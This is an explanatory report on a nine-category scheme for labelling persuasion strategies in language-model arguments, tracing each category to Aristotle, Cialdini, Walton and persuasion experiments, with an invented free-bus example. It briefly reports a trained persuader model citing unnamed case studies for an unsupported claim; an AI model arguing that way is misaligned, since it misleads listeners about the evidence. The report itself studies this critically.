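# Nine categories of persuasion strategy and their use in analysing the arguments of language models

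## The nine categories and where they come from

A persuasion strategy is something a speaker or writer does in an argument to win agreement with a claim, such as quoting a figure or answering an objection before anyone has raised it. People have been listing these strategies for more than two thousand years. One of the newest lists has nine categories. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) introduced it to describe how large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, argue when their task is to change someone's mind.

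The same claim can be supported with different kinds of reasons. Suppose someone argues that a city should make its buses free. (The city and every example about its buses are invented.) They might cite a number: "When Eastford scrapped its fares, bus trips rose by a third within a year. We should do the same." They could instead point out that the city's own transport engineers back the plan, describe a pensioner who counts her coins before deciding whether she can visit her sister in hospital, or mention that half the towns in the county have already made their buses free. They could also answer the obvious objection in advance: "You'll say we can't afford it, but collecting the fares eats up most of what they bring in."

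A list of strategies gives those differences names, so somebody comparing two speeches can say more than that the second felt colder or pushier. Two readers can also mark the strategies in the same speech separately and check whether they agree. If they do, they can count the strategies and compare one speaker with another, or a language model before and after training.

These are the nine.

| Category | What the persuader does |
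|---|---|
| Evidential appeals | Backs the claim with facts, data or reasoning |
| Authority appeals | Leans on an expert, a rule, or somebody's trustworthiness or moral standing |
| Emotional appeals | Speaks to the listener's feelings or values |
| Social appeals | Points to what other people think or do |
| Common ground appeals | Starts from something both sides already accept |
| Gradual concession | Wins assent to a mild point, then moves toward the contested one |
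| Framing effects | Presents the same facts in a different light |
| Rhetoric | Uses wording for effect, such as a metaphor or a question that expects no answer |
| Preemptive rebuttal | Answers an objection before the listener makes it |

### Who made the list, and out of what

The nine categories come from a paper by Peixuan Han, Zijia Liu and Jiaxuan You of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, which appeared in May 2025 and later at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Most of the paper is about training a small language model, by trial and error, to persuade other models. Nobody told the model which strategies to use, so Han and colleagues wanted to see which ones it had picked up. They wrote a short definition and an example for each of the nine categories, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark which ones appeared in the arguments.

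Labelling the strategies in a model's arguments is useful because training can reward a model for results without specifying how to achieve them, so someone has to read the arguments to find out how it did. The risk of misuse makes this more urgent. Han and colleagues warn that persuasive models deployed without safeguards could be used to manipulate opinions or spread misinformation. They want users to know when an AI is persuading them and to be able to opt out.

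The paper describes its nine categories as following prior work and cites two sources, the psychologist Robert Cialdini's *Influence* (2007 edition) and Braca and Dondio's *Developing persuasive systems for marketing* (2023). It doesn't specify which category comes from which source, or why there are nine. We can therefore only guess at each category's origin from its resemblance to earlier ones, though for most of the categories the resemblance is strong.

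The oldest source behind both works is Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which held that a speech can persuade in three ways: through the character of the speaker (ethos), through the state of mind it creates in the audience (pathos), and through the proof, or apparent proof, in the words themselves (logos). For Aristotle, ethos had to come from the speech itself, not from the speaker's existing reputation. He treated witnesses and contracts separately, because a speaker uses them but does not have to invent them. The modern category of authority appeals includes both ethos and the use of witnesses. Han and colleagues' example of such an appeal, quoting the World Health Organization, is closer to calling a witness than to ethos in Aristotle's sense.

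The word "rhetoric" also has a narrower meaning in the table, where it covers only turns of phrase, than it had for Aristotle. He meant the ability to see what means of persuasion are available in any given case, which would cover all nine rows. He treated phrasing separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Rhetoric* (2002), the first two books of the work deal with what to say and the third deals largely with how to say it, and the two parts may not have belonged together originally.

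Cialdini came at the subject from the sales floor. He wanted to know what makes one person say yes to another's request, and after years of laboratory experiments he decided that the laboratory wasn't enough. For nearly three years he watched professionals at work, often under a false identity. He would answer a newspaper advertisement for trainees at, say, an encyclopedia or vacuum-cleaner company, and let the company teach him its methods. He came away with thousands of tactics and sorted most of them under six principles:

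- reciprocation: people feel they must repay a favor;
- consistency: they want to stay in line with what they have already said or done;
- social proof: they look to what others are doing;
- liking: they agree more readily with people they like;
- authority: they defer to experts and officials;
- scarcity: they want what is running out.

Cialdini left out self-interest, the wish to get the most and give up the least, because he thought it went without saying. The 2007 edition has six principles. His 2016 book *Pre-Suasion* added a seventh, unity, which is the pull of a shared identity, as Neuroscience Marketing's *What is Unity, Cialdini’s 7th Principle?* recounts.

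This makes *Influence* a slightly odd source for a list about debating. The book is about purchases, donations and votes, and especially about how people say yes without thinking. A debater, by contrast, wants somebody to believe something, and usually has to give reasons to a person who is arguing back.

Braca and Dondio, two computer scientists at Technological University Dublin, combined the two traditions in one scheme. Their paper, written for people who build advertising systems, chatbots and online shops, reviews research published between 1968 and 2023. It describes about twenty techniques under the headings of psychology, philosophy and communication. Psychology includes framing, flattery and all six of Cialdini's principles. Philosophy contains Aristotle's three modes, and communication covers devices of wording such as repetition and the rhetorical question. The review has no experiment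 of its own and does not test whether two readers would classify the same sentence the same way.

They had good reason to tidy up the existing definitions, which they write show "considerable redundancy", with many techniques feeding into one another. Their own scheme still has some overlap. Authority appears both among the psychological principles and under ethos, where the example is a doctor who claims to be qualified to give advice. Yet a sentence about what veterinarians suggest is classed under logos, as a rational argument. Any shorter list built from this material would keep some of the overlap.

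Most of the nine categories have an obvious counterpart in these sources. Evidential, authority and emotional appeals correspond roughly to logos, ethos and pathos. Social appeals are the same as social proof. Common ground appeals closely resemble the principle of liking. Braca and Dondio illustrate liking with "We both believe in protecting the environment for future generations", and the common-ground example from Han and colleagues begins "We both care deeply about the success of this project". The review treats framing and rhetoric as separate topics.

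Gradual concession resembles a sales tactic called the foot in the door, in which the seller gets a small request granted and then makes a larger one. Han and colleagues' version uses claims instead of requests. Someone arguing for free buses might first ask the listener to agree that nobody should miss a hospital appointment because they can't afford the bus fare, and only later bring up abolishing fares for everyone.

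The origin of preemptive rebuttal is less clear. None of Cialdini's six principles resembles it. The closest match in the review is antanagoge, a device that sets a good point against an admitted bad one, as when a company concedes that its product is expensive and then praises the quality. But antanagoge works just as well on a criticism that somebody has already made. The category may owe more to the training experiment, which gave the persuader objections that the other side was likely to hold. The table has no row for reciprocation or scarcity, which involve tactics such as free samples and last-chance offers that suit a shop better than a debate.

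### Persuader, listener, label, unit

In this report, the persuader is whoever argues for the claim, and the listener is whoever's opinion the persuader is trying to change. Han and colleagues call the listener the "persuadee", and other researchers use "target". Either role can be filled by a person or a language model.

In this report, a category is one of the nine strategies in the table, and a technique is an item from a more detailed list. Hypophora, for example, is the technique of asking a question and then answering it yourself. It would fall under the category of rhetoric.

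A label records that a category is present in a text, and the annotator is the person or model that assigns it. A text can have several labels. For example, Han and colleagues mark three categories in a paragraph where their trained model argues that putting productivity above everything else can harm well-being and creativity. The model first grants that the opponent's arguments are valid and explains why the opponent might value productivity so highly, which they count as preemptive rebuttal. They label its discussion of stress, burnout and lost creativity as evidential appeal. The model asks only that productivity be balanced with other things, which they count as gradual concession because a call for balance is easier to accept than a flat contradiction.

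The unit is the stretch of text that gets the label: a sentence, one speaker's turn, or a whole conversation. The choice of unit can greatly change a result. Suppose the supporter of free buses speaks three times, four sentences each time, and quotes the Eastford figure once but gives no other evidence. Evidential appeals then appear in about 8 percent of units if each sentence is labelled (one in twelve), 33 percent if each turn is labelled (one in three), and 100 percent if the whole conversation gets one label. A percentage therefore means very little unless the reader knows which unit was used.

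### Present, effective, honest

An annotator who labels a sentence as an evidential appeal is judging only that the sentence uses that strategy, not whether the appeal was effective or honest. People often confuse these judgments, partly because "persuasive" can describe either what a speech attempts or what it achieves.

A strategy works if it changes the listener's opinion, so testing it means measuring that opinion before and after, and separating the strategy's effect from everything else in the conversation. Aristotle distinguished this effect from what the speaker was doing. He wrote that the function of rhetoric is not simply to succeed in persuading but to find the means of coming as near to success as the case allows, just as a doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never be well. Braca and Dondio (2023) study the effect directly in *Persuasive communication systems*,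 a different paper from the one that Han and colleagues cite. They use machine learning to identify which people respond well to which techniques.

An argument's success is also a poor measure of its quality. Cialdini retells an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which somebody with five pages to copy asked to go ahead of people waiting for a library copying machine. Sixty percent agreed when the person gave no reason, and 94 percent agreed when the person added "because I'm in a rush". But 93 percent also agreed when the person said "because I have to make some copies", which is no reason to let them go first. The favor was tiny, and Cialdini grants that in many situations people do not respond so mechanically.

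Judging honesty requires a third kind of check, comparing the text with the facts. An annotator who sees only the text will label the sentence about Eastford an "evidential appeal" whether bus trips there really rose by a third or the persuader made the figure up. Han and colleagues instructed annotators to identify which strategies occur, not to verify anything. Aristotle also anticipated this distinction when he wrote that the same skill finds both real and apparent proofs, and that a man is a sophist because of his moral purpose, not his ability. He could list a strategy without approving of it, as when he counted the audience's emotions among the three means of persuasion but disliked speakers who moved a judge to anger or pity ("one might as well warp a carpenter's rule before using it").

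A label is not an accusation, although some of the categories' sources might suggest otherwise. Braca and Dondio present many of their techniques as ways of exploiting errors in reasoning, and Cialdini calls his principles "weapons of influence". But Cialdini also argues that nobody has time to examine everything, and that relying on shortcuts may be the most rational policy over a lifetime. If a persuader tells a voter that most of the city's bus drivers want fares abolished, that is a social appeal, but the claim may be true and the voter may have good reason to care about the drivers' opinion.

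## Appeals to evidence, authority, emotion and other people's opinions

Four of the nine categories differ in what the persuader offers as a reason: a fact or a piece of reasoning, somebody's standing, a feeling or value, or what other people do and think. Han and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o define each of the four in only two sentences, so single words greatly affect what a category covers. The words "reasoning" and "values" make the evidence and emotion categories much broader than their names suggest.

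### Evidential appeals

Han and colleagues define an evidential appeal as backing a claim with facts, data, statistics or logical reasoning. Their example is citing research that shows half an hour of exercise a day can significantly reduce the risk of heart disease. A persuader arguing for free buses could cite the rise in Eastford's bus trips in its first year without fares.

Statistics, examples and inferences all fit that definition, and they go wrong in different ways. A statistic sums up many cases in one number, which may be false, or true but misleading, for instance if Eastford also opened a hospital on its busiest route that year. An example is one case that the persuader presents as typical. "My cousin in Eastford took a job across town the week the buses went free" may be true but unrepresentative. An inference draws a conclusion from things the listener already knows or will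 readily grant: "Drivers spend half of every stop waiting for people to find their change. Without fares they could leave sooner, so the same buses could make more trips." Looking up a source won't settle whether that conclusion follows. A critic has to find the weak step, for instance that free buses would attract more passengers, who would make the stops longer again.

The Eastford argument combines a figure, the example of a single town, and the inference, in "We should do the same", that what happened there would happen here. An annotator would give the whole argument one label, evidential appeal.

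The words "logical reasoning" make the category so wide, because anyone who argues for a claim gives a reason for it and is therefore reasoning, well or badly. In Han and colleagues' labelled sample, the model's passage about stress, burnout and lost creativity counts as an evidential appeal, although it contains no figure, study or case, only the assertion that putting productivity first has those effects.

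*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses an equally wide label, logos, named after Aristotle's term. It covers logical argument, factual evidence, examples, statistics and causal reasoning. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to check for logos in thousands of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Half of the replies had changed the poster's mind and half had not. About 97 percent of all the replies contained logos, so the label is little help in telling the two halves apart.

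The category also covers both checkable evidence and vague references to evidence. Han and colleagues told their persuader not to use unverified information, but in one of their sample conversations about the minimum wage, the trained model cites case studies, without naming any, to claim that wage rises demonstrably lead to lasting unemployment. That claim would get the same label as one citing a real study with a date and a sample size.

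Most of what falls outside this category is bare assertion. "Free buses would transform this city" repeats the claim with more enthusiasm and gives no reason for it. The remark about drivers waiting for change counts because it gives a reason, even without data.

### Authority appeals

A persuader makes an authority appeal by emphasizing expertise, trustworthiness or moral authority. Invoking an expert or a rule also counts. Han and colleagues give an example that quotes the World Health Organization on the millions of lives that vaccination saves every year. In the bus example, a persuader might say, "The city's chief transport engineer says our network could carry the extra passengers."

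Logic textbooks traditionally listed this kind of argument among the fallacies. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, takes a milder view. People can't avoid relying on doctors and engineers, so they should accept an expert's word provisionally and know what to ask about it. Walton, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, first set out the structure of the argument in 1989. In slightly simplified wording, it goes like this:

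- E is an expert in domain D.
- E asserts that A is true.
- A lies within D.
- Therefore, it is plausible that A is true.

Here E is the engineer, D is transport engineering, and A is the claim that the network could carry the extra passengers. A later version, from 2008, folds the point about the domain into the opening premise. Walton pairs the scheme with six critical questions, which a listener can put to any argument of this form:

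- expertise: how credible is the engineer as an expert?
- field: is she an expert in the field that the claim belongs to?
- opinion: what did she actually assert? (Perhaps she said that the network could cope if the city bought forty more buses.)
- trustworthiness: is she personally reliable?
- consistency: does her claim fit with what other experts assert?
- backup evidence: does she have evidence, such as passenger counts, or only an impression?

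The engineer knows about buses and roads, but whether taxpayers should pay for them isn't an engineering question. If the persuader moves from "the engineer says it would work" to "the engineer says we should do it", the argument relies on her authority outside her field.

Walton calls the argument defeasible, meaning that its conclusion stands only until somebody finds a good reason to withdraw it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher John Pollock, you conclude that an object is red because it looks red, then learn that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but you have lost your reason for thinking so. Similarly, learning that the engineer's brother sells buses would weaken the case for taking her word, but it wouldn't show that the network can't cope.

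If asking a question is enough to suspend an argument, a critic can suspend it forever by asking more questions. Walton therefore distinguishes two kinds of question. Some suspend the argument until the arguer answers them, while others have no effect unless the critic offers some evidence. He builds this distinction into Carneades, a computer system for modelling arguments, by giving the arguer the burden of proof for some questions and the critic the burden for the rest.

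A more basic objection comes from the philosopher Moti Mizrahi, who argued in 2013 that an expert's say-so gives weak support or none, even when every premise is true, because studies have found experts only slightly more accurate than chance. Walton replies that Mizrahi is looking for a deductive or statistical rule, when the scheme is only a guide to what people should presume until they have evidence to the contrary. Walton seems right about the form of the argument, but his reply doesn't justify the presumption in a field where experts do perform that badly, and there the answer to the question about expertise would be "not very credible". A listener needs to know how accurate experts in the particular field have been, which neither the scheme nor a general average can show.

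Annotators don't ask these questions. They give "Experts agree that free buses work" the authority label even though the persuader hasn't named any experts. Walton counts that omission among the most common faults in everyday appeals to expertise. He also thinks people tend to question experts too little, and a clever arguer can exploit this deference by making anyone who doubts the expert look presumptuous.

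The category is also wider than the scheme. Walton treats experts as one kind of authority among others, and a persuader who invokes a rule may not need an expert. If someone argues that the city charter guarantees every resident access to public services, the listener should ask whether the charter contains that guarantee and whether charging a bus fare violates it. Neither question is about expertise. Moral authority is a third kind. A bishop who has run a food bank for thirty years may know nothing about bus budgets, yet people may reasonably listen to her on what a city owes its poorest residents.

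Persuaders can also cite their own expertise, as in "I planned bus routes for twenty years, and I'm telling you this will work." The definition does not distinguish this from quoting the engineer. Chen and colleagues also combine the two, under the label "ethos". In one of their examples, a person who has lived beside a pipeline since childhood warns about fracking. In another, someone trusts a climate forecast because the forecaster has a Nobel Prize.

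Citing an expert differs from claiming to be one because a citation gives the listener something to check. If a persuader cites an engineer's report, the listener can find it and see whether the persuader quoted it fairly. When the persuader claims to be the expert, the listener can't make that check, and bias is a bigger worry because the person vouching for the claim is also trying to win the argument. A language model that writes "in my twenty years as a planner" has invented the credential.

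An argument that mentions an expert isn't always an appeal to authority. "Engineers designed these buses to carry eighty people" just gives a fact about the buses. "The engineers who designed these buses want them to be free" is an appeal to authority because it relies on readers trusting the engineers' judgment.

### Emotional appeals

Han and colleagues define an emotional appeal as one to the listener's "feelings or values". They include appeals that use fear and threats, empathy and personal stories, humor, pride and guilt. In their example, the speaker asks a parent to imagine the joy on a child's face when the parent comes home early to play. An emotional appeal for free buses might describe a pensioner counting out her fare to the hospital.

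Only some emotions are relevant to the claim. Pity for the pensioner is relevant if the fare keeps her at home, because abolishing it would then remove the reason people pity her. If pensioners in this city already travel free, her story is just as sad but no longer supports the claim.

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* helps explain why a feeling can be a reasonable response to an argument. He describes fear as a kind of pain at the thought of a coming harm, and pity as a kind of pain at harm to someone who doesn't deserve it. Both emotions involve beliefs that a critic can dispute, such as the belief that the harm is coming or that the person didn't deserve it. An argument that frightens a city about losing its last bus route is bad if the route is safe, but may be good if the council votes next week on closing it.

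In other cases, the feeling is part of what the persuader is promising. Chen and colleagues give an example in which someone recommends comfortable furniture for the feeling of being at home. This appeal to emotion is reasonable because comfort is a large part of what people want from a sofa. The child's joy is a similar reason for coming home early.

Pride is easier to misuse. "We were the first city in the county to light our streets, so let's be the first to free our buses" might please a local audience, but nothing about the streetlights shows that abolishing fares is a good idea. A joke about the ticket machine that has eaten everybody's change since 1994 might do no more than make the speaker likable. (If the machine really is that bad, of course, the joke contains an argument.)

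The word "values" extends the category well beyond emotion. "A cleaner on minimum wage shouldn't pay the same fare as a surgeon" appeals to fairness, and a person could say it without any emotion. Almost every argument about what a city should do depends on some value. The Eastford figure supports free buses only if more bus trips are a good thing, perhaps because they mean cleaner air or fewer lonely people. If an annotator counts every value that an argument takes for granted, nearly all policy arguments become emotional appeals. Counting only the values that the persuader brings up is more workable, but the definition leaves that decision to the annotator.

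"You should be ashamed to live in a city that makes sick people walk to hospital" is clearly an emotional appeal, since the persuader is trying to make the listener feel guilty. "In a survey, forty percent of pensioners said that bus fares made them anxious" presents a feeling as data, so it is an evidential appeal unless the persuader goes on to appeal to the listener's sympathy.

### Social appeals

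In the annotators' instructions, a social appeal invokes social proof, consensus or norms. The definition gives "everyone is doing it" as a typical argument and also includes group norms and the fear of ostracism. In Han and colleagues' office example, most of the team have completed a training program, so it would probably benefit you as well. To argue for free buses, the persuader can point to the other towns in the county.

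The word "norm" has two meanings. A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, argue that researchers had confused the two because people usually approve of what they commonly do. But descriptive norms influence behavior by giving people information about what is likely to work, while injunctive norms influence it through the prospect of social reward or punishment.

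They tested the idea by studying litter in a hospital parking garage. They first either cleaned the floor or covered it with rubbish. On the way back to the car, each driver passed an assistant who either dropped a handbill on the floor or just walked by. The driver then found a large handbill under the windshield wiper, with no bins nearby.

When the assistant walked by, 32 percent of drivers littered in the dirty garage and 14 percent in the clean one. When the assistant dropped a handbill, the figures were 54 percent and 6 percent. Cialdini and colleagues argue that seeing somebody litter made drivers look at the floor, where they could see what other people had been doing. The widespread disapproval of littering was presumably the same in both garages.

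They also predicted that a single piece of litter in a clean place would reduce littering, because it would make people notice how clean everything else was. The evidence for this is weaker. In a second experiment, at an amusement park, 18 percent of visitors littered on a spotless path and 10 percent on a path with one handbill, a difference that chance could explain. FORRT's *Social Norms*, an open textbook chapter, describes a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues that again found that clean or dirty surroundings affected littering. But in that study, even one piece of litter could lead people to litter.

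A persuader can unintentionally set the two kinds of norm against each other. Someone who says "Half the passengers on the number 9 don't pay, and everyone knows that's wrong" expresses disapproval of fare-dodging but also tells the listener that it is normal. The label "social appeal" covers both messages.

The strength of a descriptive norm as a reason depends on how the other people made up their minds. If each town in the county studied its own budget before abolishing fares, their agreement is decent evidence that the policy is affordable. If every town copied its neighbor, their agreement is little more evidence than the first town's decision alone. Approval is a different kind of reason. "People around here think it's wrong to charge a child for getting to school" doesn't help estimate costs, but it may help a councillor decide what residents would accept.

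A threat of exclusion, such as "Vote against this and nobody on your street will talk to you," goes further. It gives the listener a motive to say she agrees, or to vote that way, but no reason to think free buses are a good idea. An experiment that measures persuasion by asking listeners for their opinion might not distinguish a listener who gives in to the pressure from one who has changed her mind.

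Sentences about what other people do aren't always social appeals. "Half the city's residents take a bus at least once a week" shows how many people the policy would affect and doesn't suggest that anyone should follow the crowd. Sometimes other people's opinions are the facts at issue. Chen and colleagues give the prediction that a candidate will win because he leads in the polls as an example of logos, which makes sense because voters' opinions are direct evidence of how they will vote. The same poll would be a social appeal if somebody used it to argue that he deserves to win.

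### Thinking it through or taking a shortcut

Listeners can weigh a reason carefully or be persuaded by it with hardly any thought. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, sets out a theory of this difference in seven principles. "Elaboration" means careful thinking about information relevant to the issue. Its likelihood depends on the listener's motivation and ability to think. A bus passenger who pays two fares a day has a motive, but she may lack the ability if she knows nothing about city budgets or is trying to read the leaflet while looking after children.

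If a listener has both the motive and the ability to think about a message, she takes the central route and compares the persuader's reasons with what she already knows. Mostly favorable thoughts will move her toward the claim, and mostly unfavorable ones can move her away from it, as long as she retains them. If she lacks the motive or the ability, her opinion may still shift by the peripheral route, in response to a cue such as an attractive speaker, an expert's title or a long list of arguments. Without a cue, she keeps the opinion she had.

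Petty and Cacioppo describe the two routes as the ends of a continuum of how much a listener thinks. They hold that opinions formed by the central route last longer, predict behavior better and stand up better to opposing arguments. The central route isn't necessarily fair or correct, though, because a listener may think hard only to defend what she already believed.

Not every kind of mental effort counts as central. Suppose the head of the bus company, who would lose the fare money, argues for free buses. A listener might agree with him because she reasons that nobody argues against his own interests unless he is sincere. That takes some thought, but Petty and Cacioppo would still call it peripheral, because she has been thinking about the speaker and not about the buses.

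The categories describe the text, but the route to persuasion depends on the listener, so the same appeal can work by different routes. Petty and Cacioppo illustrate this with an invented cigarette advertisement that shows a couple riding through mountains, above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. An older smoker worried about tar might study the list and, if it contained good information about health, be persuaded by the central route. A teenage nonsmoker might notice only that there are a lot of reasons, which makes the list a peripheral cue. An older nonsmoker might briefly find the brand more appealing because of the mountains, without giving it any real thought. But for teenagers who smoke to look tough, the rugged image may be the information they care about, so it works as an argument.

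Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, tested the theory with an advertisement for an imaginary disposable razor. They showed 160 students this ad along with eleven others. Some students expected to choose a razor as a free gift and read that the new brand would soon be on sale in their city. The others expected to choose a toothpaste and read that the razor was going to the East Coast. The ad gave either strong or weak reasons for buying the razor and pictured either two famous athletes or two ordinary middle-aged people from Bakersfield, California. The students rated the razor on a scale from −4 to +4.

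| What was at stake, and who endorsed the razor | Weak reasons | Strong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Little at stake, ordinary people | −0.12 | 0.96 |
| Little at stake, athletes | 1.21 | 1.85 |
| Razor to choose, ordinary people | −1.10 | 1.98 |
| Razor to choose, athletes | −1.36 | 1.80 |

The athletes raised the rating by about 1.1 points among students with little at stake, but made no reliable difference among students who were about to choose a razor. The quality of the reasons mattered more to the students choosing a razor. Strong reasons raised their ratings by about 3.1 points, compared with 0.9 for the others.

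An annotator using the nine categories would probably find an evidential appeal in both versions of the ad. The strong version reports comparison tests in which the razor gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The weak version reports tests in which it gave no more nicks or cuts than the competition, and adds that the razor "floats in water with a minimum of rust". Both would get the same label, even though the strong version's reasons left interested students liking the razor and the weak version's left them disliking it. The headline "Professional Athletes Agree" might count as an authority appeal or a social one. Applying one of Walton's original questions would show that athletes are celebrities and not experts on shaving.

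In an earlier study, Petty and Cacioppo varied the attractiveness of the people in a shampoo ad. They expected looks to matter only to readers with little at stake, but looks mattered equally to readers with more at stake. Petty and colleagues suggest that the models' hair may have served as visible evidence that the shampoo worked. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result, and it exposes a weakness in the theory. If the same picture can count as a cue or an argument, a researcher can often find an interpretation that fits any result. The razor experiment is more convincing because its designers checked in advance that most people considered an endorser's fame irrelevant to the quality of a razor.

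All four kinds of appeal can work by either route, as the bus arguments show.

| Category | The listener weighs the reason | The listener takes a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Asks whether Eastford is similar enough to her own city | Sees a percentage and assumes somebody has done the research |
| Authority | Reads the engineer's report and checks her passenger counts | Thinks that an engineer must know |
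| Emotional | Considers how many people the fare keeps away from hospital | Feels sad about the pensioner and warms to the proposal |
| Social | Asks what the other towns learned about the cost | Assumes that so many towns can't be wrong |

The right-hand column can be a reasonable choice because, as Cialdini points out, nobody has time to examine everything. Petty and Cacioppo described the two routes in people. Han and colleagues used language models as listeners, but their experiment doesn't test whether models have anything like those routes.

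Chen and colleagues found that longer replies on ChangeMyView were more likely to change people's minds, and that length was the strongest positive predictor among the nine text features they examined. Longer replies may contain better reasons, or they may only appear to. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment must vary the quality of the reasons while keeping their number the same. Petty and colleagues did this with razor advertisements that each gave five selling points.

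## Common ground, gradual concession and preemptive rebuttal

Common ground appeals, gradual concession and preemptive rebuttal are harder for an annotator to recognize than a statistic or a quotation from an engineer, because they depend on what the listener already believes or has already said. The same sentence can therefore belong to one of these categories in one conversation and not in another.

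### Common ground appeals

Han and colleagues define a common ground appeal as emphasizing agreement on "basic premises or values" before addressing differences, to make the other party more receptive. An argument for free buses might begin, "We both want people to get to their hospital appointments. We only disagree about whether they should pay for the ride."

Philosophers of language use the term more strictly. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, counts a claim as common ground if everyone in the conversation accepts it, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes that, and so on. These further conditions matter because two people can hold the same belief without being able to take it for granted in conversation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Betty emails Fred and Barney separately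 to say that she will be in town tomorrow. Both men know about the visit, but neither knows that the other does. If she had sent them a joint email, the visit would have been common ground between them. Similarly, two councillors may both think that the city's ticket machines are useless, but neither can use that as a shared premise until one of them has said so.

In Stalnaker's sense, a person can accept a claim without believing it. For example, at a party, Alice tells Bob that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier. He could correct her, but the drink doesn't matter, so he carries on the conversation as if it were a martini.

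Listeners also adjust to whatever a speaker takes for granted, which Stalnaker, following the philosopher David Lewis, calls accommodation. If Alice says she has to pick up her sister at the airport, Bob learns that she has a sister and sees no reason to question it. Stalnaker wanted to explain ordinary conversation, but a persuader can use the same habit to introduce a premise without arguing for it. "Once we stop wasting money on ticket inspectors, we can run more buses" takes for granted that the inspectors are a waste of money. A listener who replies only that the city has enough buses leaves that premise unchallenged, perhaps without believing it. If the persuader later says "as we've agreed", she is claiming more agreement than the listener gave.

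Some common ground supports a claim, and some only brings people closer. "We agree that the number 9 runs half empty after seven" supports free evening travel, because it suggests that the city could carry the extra passengers without buying more buses. "I grew up on this estate too" appeals to a shared identity. It may make the listener like or trust the speaker, as in Cialdini's principles of liking and unity, but it doesn't support any transport policy.

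Shared values can work either way. "We both think sick people should be able to reach a doctor" becomes a reason for free buses once the persuader adds that fares keep some sick people at home. "We both love this city" is compatible with any policy the council might consider. Han and colleagues' example, in which two people care about the same project, is closer to the second, since it gives them a reason to cooperate but doesn't favor any particular solution. Their definition mentions premises and values but not identities, so an annotator has to decide whether growing up on the same estate counts as common ground.

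Rogerian argument requires much more of the persuader. In a 1951 lecture, the psychotherapist Carl Rogers suggested that people stuck in a quarrel should restate each other's ideas and feelings, accurately enough to satisfy the other person, before replying. In 1970 Richard Young, Alton Becker and Kenneth Pike turned this into a pattern for writers. The writer first shows that she understands the reader's position and describes when it would be right. She then presents her own position, describes when that would be right, and explains what the reader would gain by adopting parts of it. She might write to someone who wants to keep bus fares, "You're worried that people won't look after something they get for nothing. In a city where vandals wrecked the buses every weekend, I'd want to keep the fares too."

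In Rogers's version, the listener judges whether the restatement is fair, and a speaker who really understands the listener's view may end up changing their own. Han and colleagues ruled out such a change for their persuader, instructing it not to let the other side's beliefs affect it and never to switch positions. A model with those instructions can still write paragraphs in the Rogerian pattern.

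Moral reframing also starts from the listener's beliefs. The researchers Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer noticed that people tend to argue from their own moral values, even with someone who holds different ones. They proposed arguing from the listener's values instead, and they and others have since tested this in experiments. A persuader who wants free buses for the sake of equality might tell a listener who values self-reliance, "Free buses would get people off benefits and into work."

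A common ground appeal can work even if the persuader doesn't share the value. If he says, "You and I both believe that people should stand on their own feet", he is making a common ground appeal, though he is also lying if he doesn't believe it. Without the "you and I", he hasn't pointed to any agreement, so an annotator might instead choose the label "emotional appeal", which covers appeals to the listener's values.

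### Gradual concession

In a gradual concession, the persuader first guides the listener to accept "a mild or ambiguous point", then leads them toward a more controversial claim. The speaker in Han and colleagues' example is unusually open about this, asking whether the listener agrees that improving communication is crucial and explaining that once they agree, they can move on to specific tools.

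A persuader can seek agreement on a mild point or an ambiguous one. "Nobody should miss a hospital appointment because they can't afford the bus" is mild. Most people will agree with it, and they will still know what they agreed to when the persuader moves on, so they can reject the conclusion without contradicting themselves. "Public transport should be affordable for everyone" is ambiguous. A listener may agree because she thinks fares should be low, then hear that some people can't afford any fare, so she has already agreed to abolish fares. To reject that conclusion without seeming to contradict herself, she first has to notice that the persuader has changed the meaning of "affordable for everyone".

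The sales tactic behind this category, the foot in the door, is named after door-to-door selling. The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported two experiments on it in 1966. In the first, a caller asked housewives in Palo Alto, California, a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing every household product. About 53 percent of the women who had answered the first questions agreed, compared with 22 percent of those who received only the second call.

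In the other experiment, the large request was to put up a big, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. Only about 17 percent of people agreed if they hadn't been asked for anything before. Among people who had earlier agreed to display a small sign about safe driving, 76 percent did. Nearly half agreed even when the earlier request came from a different person and was to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, which gives no reason to put up a road safety sign. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small request may start to see themselves as the sort of person who helps with such things.

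That explanation may not apply to arguments, where people agree to claims rather than favors. A mild claim can be a real premise for a stronger one, so a listener might accept the stronger claim because the reasoning is good. She might also accept it because she wants to seem consistent, and the label is the same in both cases.

The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order, starting with a large request and following its refusal with a smaller one. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and five colleagues asked college students to work unpaid with juvenile delinquents for two hours a week, for at least two years. Everybody refused. The researchers then asked whether they would take a group of them to the zoo for two hours, and half agreed. Of the students who heard only the zoo request, 17 percent agreed. The advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request.

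Cialdini's explanation was that the asker appears to have made a concession, so the other person feels obliged to make one in return. That fits the result with the second person, who hadn't conceded anything. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 and found similarly high rates of agreement, according to FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*. In SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, they add that further analyses supported the reciprocity explanation.

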